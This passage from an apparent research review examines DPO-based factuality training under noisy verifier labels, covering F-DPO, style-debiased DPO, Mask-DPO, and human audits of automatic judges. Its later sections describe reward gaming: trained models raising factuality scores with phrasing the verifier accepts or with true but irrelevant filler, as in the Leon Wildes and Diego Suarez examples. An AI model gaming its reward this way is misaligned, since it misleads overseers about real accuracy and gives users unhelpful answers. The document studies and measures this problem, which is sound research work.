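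A target this large also turns a narrow majority of labels into a near-certain preference. If 40% of otherwise similar pairs are flipped, plain DPO settles at a margin of 0.41 and F-DPO at about 9.3. If the judge mislabels 60% of the pairs of some type, the margins are −0.41 and −9.3. F-DPO therefore tolerates random errors on average, but it greatly amplifies systematic ones if training runs long enough. Chaduvula and colleagues found that λ = 20 already clearly outperformed plain DPO, so a much smaller target may give most of the benefit.

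They test the two changes separately in an ablation. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. GPT-4o-mini also produced the training labels.

| Model | Plain DPO | Swap only | Target margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
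| Llama-3-8B | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 20.0% | 16.3% | 13.1% | 7.9% |

The target margin alone helped more than the swap alone, and the combination did best on four of the five models. But the "target margin only" runs probably also removed almost all the influence of misordered pairs. Without the swap, a misordered pair has Δh = −1, so the formula adds 10 to its margin instead of subtracting it, and the push on that pair drops to about 0.00005. If the code follows the printed formula, the last two columns compare effectively deleting misordered pairs with reversing them, and reversing them lowered the average from 13.1% to 7.9%.

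The gains were much smaller on other prompts. On AlpacaEval, with the same judge, F-DPO lowered the average rate over seven models from 3.5% to 3.1%, but Qwen3-8B got worse, going from 1.7% to 3.0%. The original rates left little room for improvement, but the large gains in the table come from prompts that resemble the training data.

Another test removed the 10,000 pairs in which the judge labelled both responses as hallucinated. F-DPO can't correct these pairs, so it trains on their original preference labels.

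| Model | Below 5 out of 10: kept | Removed | Average score: kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.8% | 2.4% | 8.84 | 8.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 9.2% | 7.90 | 7.78 |
| Qwen2-7B | 8.2% | 6.2% | 7.60 | 8.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.4% | 17.6% | 7.00 | 7.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.8% | 6.2% | 8.26 | 8.34 |

Keeping the pairs gave fewer hallucinated answers on three of the five models, but removing them gave a higher average score on four. The paper concludes that keeping them is better, citing the threefold difference for Qwen2.5-14B. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test prompts, so that difference would be 4 hallucinated answers against 12. Neither choice has a clear advantage in this test.

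*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes PerpCorrect, which relabels preference pairs without a fact-checker. It finds and corrects wrong labels using the difference in perplexity between the two responses, where perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. This looks risky for factuality, because a common misconception can have lower perplexity than the truth.

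### Pairs that differ only in style

F-DPO swaps the two responses in a pair when they are in the wrong order. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) instead swaps responses that are equally factual, to cancel a bias elsewhere in the data.

One study first trained models on synthetic texts about a set of documents, so that the models would store the contents, and then used DPO to help them retrieve it. In each pair, the chosen response is a reference answer and the rejected response is the model's own answer, which is labelled as worse without being checked. The model gpt-5-mini rated about two thirds of the rejected answers in the main dataset as factually correct.

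Such pairs are ties in factuality, but the reference answer is always labelled as preferred, so training favours whatever reference answers have in common. Here, reference answers were shorter than the model's own answers in at least 98% of pairs. DPO also suppressed correct knowledge that the model had just learned.

Style-debiased DPO keeps the usual loss where the rejected answer is wrong and inverts it where the answer is correct:

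- rejected answer wrong: −log σ(z)
- rejected answer correct: w · [−log σ(−z)], with w = p/(1 − p)

Here p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. The weight w makes the two groups' effects on style cancel. If p is one third, w is ½. Out of 300 pairs, 100 push towards the reference style at full weight and 200 push away from it at half weight, so the net effect on style is zero. The factual difference in the first 100 pairs remains. The proof covers only the start of training and assumes the style difference is the same in every pair.

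The first test used 4,609 multiple-choice questions about stories, which the models answered from memory. All runs below used the same learning rate and random seed.

| Training after the documents | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| DPO only where the rejected answer is wrong | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| IPO | 55.7% | 46.0% |
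| KTO, which scores responses singly | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| SamPO, which corrects for length | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 58.0% |

Filtering out pairs whose rejected answer was correct prevented some of the damage but produced no improvement. The best result with any combination of filter and learning rate was 56.8%. Filtering removes the misleading pairs, but the remaining pairs still differ in style as well as in truth, which is why Yamamoto and Kawahara invert pairs instead of dropping them.

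The advantage over the other methods is less certain than it appears in the table. Over three random seeds, the best checkpoints averaged 58.6% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, while the final checkpoints averaged 56.8%, only 0.6 points above no preference training. Much of the gain therefore depends on stopping at the right time, and the best checkpoint was chosen using the same test questions. The ablation also overstates the effect of inversion. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 55.8% without inversion, but that run used twice the learning rate, and the full method reached only 56.6% at that rate.

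The second test is more convincing. It uses questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year, and covers three models.

| Model | Rejected answers that were correct | Before preference training | DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 27% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

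Plain DPO did the most damage where the rejected answers were most often correct, and almost none where only a minority of them were. Each result comes from a single run, but with 35,276 questions, the differences are far too large to be sampling error.

Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test rDPO or other noise-robust losses, because they don't regard these pairs as label noise. Judging by the formulas, a loss that assumes a single flip rate would probably not have helped. The problem here is the direction of the total update, and neither cDPO nor rDPO changes that direction at the start of training, because each scales every pair's gradient by the same factor.

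With inversion, if the judge wrongly accepts a false answer, the loss trains the model to prefer that answer to the reference. Differences in style also did not cancel out in practice. On the story questions, the average output grew from 28 words to 200 at the best checkpoint and 382 at the last. At the last checkpoint, 14% of the answers repeated themselves up to the length limit.

### How much correct labels would add

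A judge can only approximate the correct order of the answers in a pair, but when questions have known answers, researchers can order the pairs correctly and measure the effect of the verifier's errors. Lin (2026; not the first author of *FLAME*) did this in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* with models that answer university-level questions about images. Lin used a Gemini model to score four answers per question, then trained the models with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

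Across six combinations of model and verifier, training on the verifier's order raised accuracy by 3.5 points on the training questions but lowered it by 1.4 points on new ones. Training on the correct order raised accuracy by 6.7 and 0.8 points. Correcting the labels therefore added 3.2 points on the training questions and 2.2 on new ones. The 2.2-point figure is rough because there were only 200 new questions, though the correct order did better in five of the six combinations. Even with correct labels, little of the gain carried over to new questions, so wrong labels weren't the main obstacle.

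Lin kept only pairs whose chosen answer had a verifier score of at least 0.9, which recovered 1.0 point of accuracy on new questions, as much as correct labels did. In one combination, stricter selection by the chosen answer's score raised the share of chosen answers that were correct from 52% to 87%, while selecting the same number of pairs by score gap lowered it to 47%. This further supports setting a minimum score for the chosen response. The result may not transfer fully to biographies, because answers to these questions are either right or wrong, while a biography with a high score can still contain several errors.

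### Labels for single sentences

Even a correctly ordered pair teaches some wrong lessons, because the chosen response usually contains false sentences and the rejected one true sentences. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave those sentences out of the loss. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, each given the text before it, so the DPO margin can be restricted to selected sentences:

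z = β · [ Σ log( π(s)/π₀(s) ) over the true sentences s of y⁺ − Σ log( π(s)/π₀(s) ) over the false sentences s of y⁻ ]

For each question, Gu and colleagues sampled 32 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the one with the highest share of true sentences as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response. The sentence labels come from the seven-billion-parameter annotator of *ANAH-v2* (2024), which outperformed GPT-4 on several benchmarks for detecting hallucinations. Training then raises the probability of the true sentences in the chosen response and lowers the probability of the false sentences in the rejected one.

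| Training | True sentences, by the annotator | FActScore, same questions | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| Tian recipe, labels from FActScore | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% |
| DPO, labels from the annotator | 68.4% | 23.4% | not reported |
| Mask-DPO, labels from the annotator | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |

Masking added 9.1 points by the annotator's count and 2.1 by FActScore. The second and third rows suggest that the source of the labels matters too, since DPO with the annotator's labels did slightly better even on FActScore, which had produced the other model's labels. In the biographies, which were unlike the training questions, Mask-DPO cut incorrect claims from 31.6 to 15.2 per response but also cut correct ones from 16.8 to 12.2. The Tian recipe left more of both, with 15.9 correct and 24.0 incorrect claims per response.

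The effect of a wrong sentence label depends on where the sentence is:

| Sentence | Wrong label | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| False, in the chosen response | true | training makes it more probable, as in DPO |
| True, in the chosen response | false | the loss ignores it |
| True, in the rejected response | false | training makes it less probable, as in DPO |
| False, in the rejected response | true | the loss ignores it |

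Two of the four labelling errors only exclude a useful sentence from training, and the other two push a sentence in the wrong direction, as DPO would have. Suppose the chosen response has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected response has five of each. DPO pushes 7 of the 20 sentences (35%) in the wrong direction. If the annotator labels 30% of false sentences as true and 10% of true sentences as false, Mask-DPO uses about 12 sentences and pushes 9% of them in the wrong direction.

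Sentence labels also limit the damage from flipped pairs. If the two responses in this example are swapped, DPO pushes 65% of the sentences in the wrong direction, while Mask-DPO pushes about 28% of the sentences it uses in the wrong direction. With perfect sentence labels, every push would be in the right direction, so the order of the pair would hardly matter. These counts make DPO look somewhat worse than it is, because its pushes largely cancel on a true sentence that appears in both responses. They also treat annotator errors as independent of the flip, though those errors usually cause it.

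The benefit depends on the annotator being reasonably accurate on single sentences. Gu and colleagues also tested SePO, which uses another model to select the tokens to train on. It reached 58.5% by the annotator's count, 10 points below plain DPO. They suggest that the selecting model, which wasn't trained on this task, couldn't judge single tokens well.

Some verifiers are too inaccurate for a mask but still good enough to rank responses. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, the verifier's most confident flags for contradicted claims were right about 29% of the time and caught 18% of such claims. A mask built from these flags would mostly penalize claims that the patient's records don't contradict. The researchers instead counted flags over whole summaries and kept pairs with a large difference. These pairs averaged 0.5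 flagged claims in the chosen summary and 4.8 in the rejected one. Even if only 29% of those flags were right, the rejected summary would contain about 1.2 more contradicted claims than the chosen one.

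## Checks of trained models by a second judge

Most of the gains reported so far are in an automatic score, often produced by the same system that labelled the training pairs. Some of the gain may therefore come from answers that the verifier scores higher but that are no more accurate. Measuring how much requires a judge that doesn't make the same mistakes as the verifier.

### How a score can rise faster than the truth

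If training does not change the verifier's error rates, r and f, the score rises by only J = 1 − r − f times the true gain, so the verifier understates the improvement.

Training can also change the error rates. In the earlier example, vague wording that raised f from 0.3 to 0.5 added as much to the expected score as ten points of real precision. A model that learns such wording scores higher without becoming more accurate.

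The false-support rate can also rise without the model learning to fool the verifier. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 claims are false and the verifier catches 20 of them. Only the falsehoods it catches lower a response's score, so training might replace 15 of those with true claims and leave the ten it missed. Actual errors then fall by half, from 30 to 15, while the errors the verifier counts fall by three quarters, from 20 to 5. The verifier now misses 10 of 15 false claims instead of 10 of 30, so its false-support rate doubles from 33% to 67%. If the same verifier then grades the model, it counts those ten falsehoods as supported in the results, just as it did in the training labels.

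### The human check of the Tian recipe

Tian and colleagues hired people through Prolific, an online recruitment service, to check answers from Llama-1-7B before and after DPO training on preference pairs ranked by FActScore. Each person received a prompt, a response and the title of a Wikipedia article, then counted the facts in the response and how many were incorrect.

| Answers and judge | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain |
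|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, people | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 points |
| Biographies, FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 points |
| Medical questions, people | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 points |
| Medical questions, FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 points |

Human evaluators also found large gains in both domains, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the verifier. FActScore's ratings of the biographies were 8.7 points too high before training and 7.5 points too high after. Its ratings of the medical answers were 12.8 points too low before training but only 3.2 points too low after, so it overstated the medical gain by 9.6 points.

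Constant error rates can't explain the medical result, because they would require a J of 27.2/17.6, or about 1.5, and J cannot exceed 1. If the human ratings are right and both judges counted the same claims, FActScore rejected at least 19% of the true medical claims before training but may have rejected as few as 4% afterwards. The trained model may have learned to state facts in a form that the verifier accepts. More relevant answers could also have raised the score if claims had to be relevant as well as correct to count, as they did in the paper's main medical results.

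The biography results have a similar problem, even though the gains measured by FActScore and by human raters closely match. For FActScore to exceed the human rating by as much as it did, it must have accepted at least 21% of the false claims before training and at least 49% after. This pattern is expected if training mainly removes the errors that the verifier can detect. However, it depends heavily on the human figures. If the true accuracy after training was 90% instead of 84.6%, the minimum would be 21% both before and after training.

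The check has several limits. The paper doesn't give the number of responses that people rated. The medical sample was also unusual. With the same model, FActScore rose by 27.2 points on the sample but by only 7.7 points (from 63.0% to 70.7%) on the full medical test set. The 17.6-point gain found by human raters is therefore probably too high for medical questions in general. For biographies, the sample and the full test set gave similar gains (25.2 and 24.4 points). The raters also checked responses against Wikipedia, as FActScore did, so they would have repeated any error caused by a gap in the article.

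GPT-4 served as another judge and also counted fewer errors after training. Tian and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come from exploiting the evaluation. That conclusion is sound for the direction of the gains, but training also changed the style of the answers, which can alter a verifier's error rates. GPT-4 rated the tuned model as less conversational on 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 questions and 65.6% of 32 Llama-2 questions.

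### How far later graders differ from the labellers

Later papers usually change something between labelling and grading, but often only the model inside the verifier.

| Work | Source of the training signal | Main factuality graders | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | fast VeriScore, run on Llama-3.3-70B | original VeriScore, run on smaller fine-tuned models | method and search engine |
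| *Only Say What You Know* | VeriScore | VeriScore, run on GPT-5 | method |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with a different prompt | the model |
| Ye and colleagues | SBERTScore and SummaC | AlignScore and FactCC | similar techniques in part |

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses a faster version of an existing verifier for training, because online training scores answers as the model writes them. The faster version takes less than five seconds per answer, compared with about two minutes for the original. The paper tests the trained model with the original verifier and presents this as partial evidence against overfitting to one judge. This is fair, because a model that had learned to exploit one set of weights would probably lose some of its gain under another. But both versions split answers into claims and search Google for evidence in the same way, so they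 would share any mistake that comes from the method. The paper acknowledges this risk and reports no human validation, citing the cost.

In *Only Say What You Know*, reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward did much less well under a GPT-5 version of VeriScore than it had in the earlier paper. The grade, which combined precision with the number of supported claims, changed by −0.7 points for Qwen3-4B, −0.5 for Qwen3-8B, +1.7 for Qwen3-14B and +6.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. These runs were baselines for the paper's own method and used different training data from the earlier paper, so the change of judge may not explain the weaker results.

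Chaduvula and colleagues have the least independent main test. GPT-4o-mini labelled the training responses under a strict prompt, then graded the trained models under a lenient one. They report that its grades had a correlation of 0.8 with human annotations, on a sample of unstated size. This correlation can't rule out a bias towards one of the models. For example, a grader could match human scores exactly except for adding one point to every answer from the new model. If the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the same average for both models, the correlation over equal numbers of answers from each would still be 0.98. That one-point bias would be larger than the reported gain of F-DPO over plain DPO for Qwen2.5-14B, which was 0.94 points.

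The paper's sample answers show that the grader also let ethics affect its factuality scores. When asked to help with a plan to break an agency's encryption, the model trained with plain DPO complied and received a factuality score of 1. GPT-4o-mini's explanation for the score was mainly that the answer promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model refused and received a 9. Some of the measured gain in factuality could therefore come from more frequent refusals.

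TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, gives better support because its answers are fixed and GPT-4o-mini had no part in the scores. On 500 of the questions, Qwen2.5-14B picked the single correct option 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after plain DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. However, the scores measure which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability, not whether the text it writes is true.

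Ye and colleagues evaluated their models with metrics that had no role in labelling. Their method raised both AlignScore and FactCC, an older classifier of factual consistency, for all four models on both datasets, with average gains of 7.7 points on AlignScore and 12.5 on FactCC. This agreement is informative because the earlier method, which always prefers the beam-search summary, raised FactCC but lowered AlignScore in four of the eight settings. For GPT-J on news, it raised FactCC from 62.4 to 73.8 but lowered AlignScore from 59.7 to 53.5, so a test on FactCC alone would have made it look successful.

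### True statements that don't answer the question

A model can also raise its score even when the verifier makes no errors. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that optimising for factuality alone led to shorter, less detailed answers. The published ablation gives only weak evidence of this. With precision as the only reward, the number of claims per answer fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0.

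The other form of gaming is clearer. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail as well as precision made this worse:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against the original model |
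|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second reward gave the best factuality figures in the table and the least helpful answers. The researchers found that those answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with this reward but without the relevance term, and saw the same behaviour. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for factuality, where the maximum is just below 1.

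Even before training, the model tended to pad its answers with such filler when it knew little about a person, and the reward did not discourage this. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the precision of the untrained model's biographies by 6.8 points, but lowered the precision of those from the model trained with the full reward by only 4.1.

The flip rate does not measure whether answers are relevant. Suppose one answer makes ten claims about Suarez, seven of them true, and another makes twelve claims about garden designers in general, all of them true. The second has higher factual precision, so a label that ranks it higher does not count as flipped, and a dataset made up of such pairs would have a flip rate of zero. A minimum score gap would keep the pair, because the scores are 100% and 70%, a gap of 30 points. An agreement filter would also keep it if the second verifier ignored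 relevance too. With the flip rate correctly set to zero, rDPO and cDPO are identical to plain DPO. Fixing the problem requires changing what the score measures, for example by adding a judgement of relevance.

### Retraining and human audits

Amatya and colleagues retrained models with five factuality methods, including FLAME and the online reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and graded them all the same way. None substantially improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before this training, the model's biographies had a VeriScore precision of 35.1%, compared with 33.8% after FLAME and 34.2% after training with the online reward. These are weak tests of the original recipes because the online reward run used about a tenth of the published training steps, and every method trained only a small set of added weights.

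A larger rerun of FLAME with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 reproduced part of the original result. The full recipe beat ordinary training by 2.6 FActScore points on biographies, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. Its win rate on general instructions was 37.7% instead of the published 51.2%, though the rerun had to use substitute reward models and a newer judge.

Another of the five methods, FactAlign, trains on single responses labelled as good or bad. Its released model had a higher combined score for precision and detail than the original model with both sources of evidence, by 2.7 points with web search and 3.1 points with an index of Wikipedia. The source made much more difference to the models built on Llama-3.1. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points, and the model trained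 with the online reward went from scoring slightly below the untrained model to scoring significantly above it.

Two authors also checked 300 claims by hand, 50 from each of the five trained models and 50 from the untrained one, without seeing the automatic labels. In 78% of cases, they agreed on whether the evidence supported the claim. Where they agreed, VeriScore's labels matched theirs 84% of the time. They confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of its rejections.

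VeriScore thus erred mostly by being too strict, which makes it less sensitive to gains. If the same shares held for all of the untrained model's biography claims, about 57% would be supported instead of 35%, and a true gain of ten points would appear as about six. This could explain some of the missing improvement.

The audit's published figures pool all six models, so they provide little evidence about whether training changed the verifier's error rates. Separate figures would also be imprecise, because with about 25 rejected claims per model, the share of correct rejections has a standard error of nearly ten percentage points.

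*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) used a more suitable design, although it studied a system that consults VeriScore while writing rather than one trained on VeriScore's labels. Six annotators judged sentences from this system and from a baseline that only retrieved documents, which made it possible to compare how well VeriScore agreed with people on each. Agreement was no lower for the system that used VeriScore, but excluding undecided cases left only 95 annotations, too few to detect a moderate difference.

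The same design would work for preference training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-support rate from 30% to 40% at the 5% significance level, a study would need about 350 false claims from each model, if errors are independent. At the error counts Tian and colleagues reported for Llama-2, getting that many would take about 70 biographies from the model before DPO and 175 from the model after it. Having people check them all, at four dollars each, would cost roughly $1,000.
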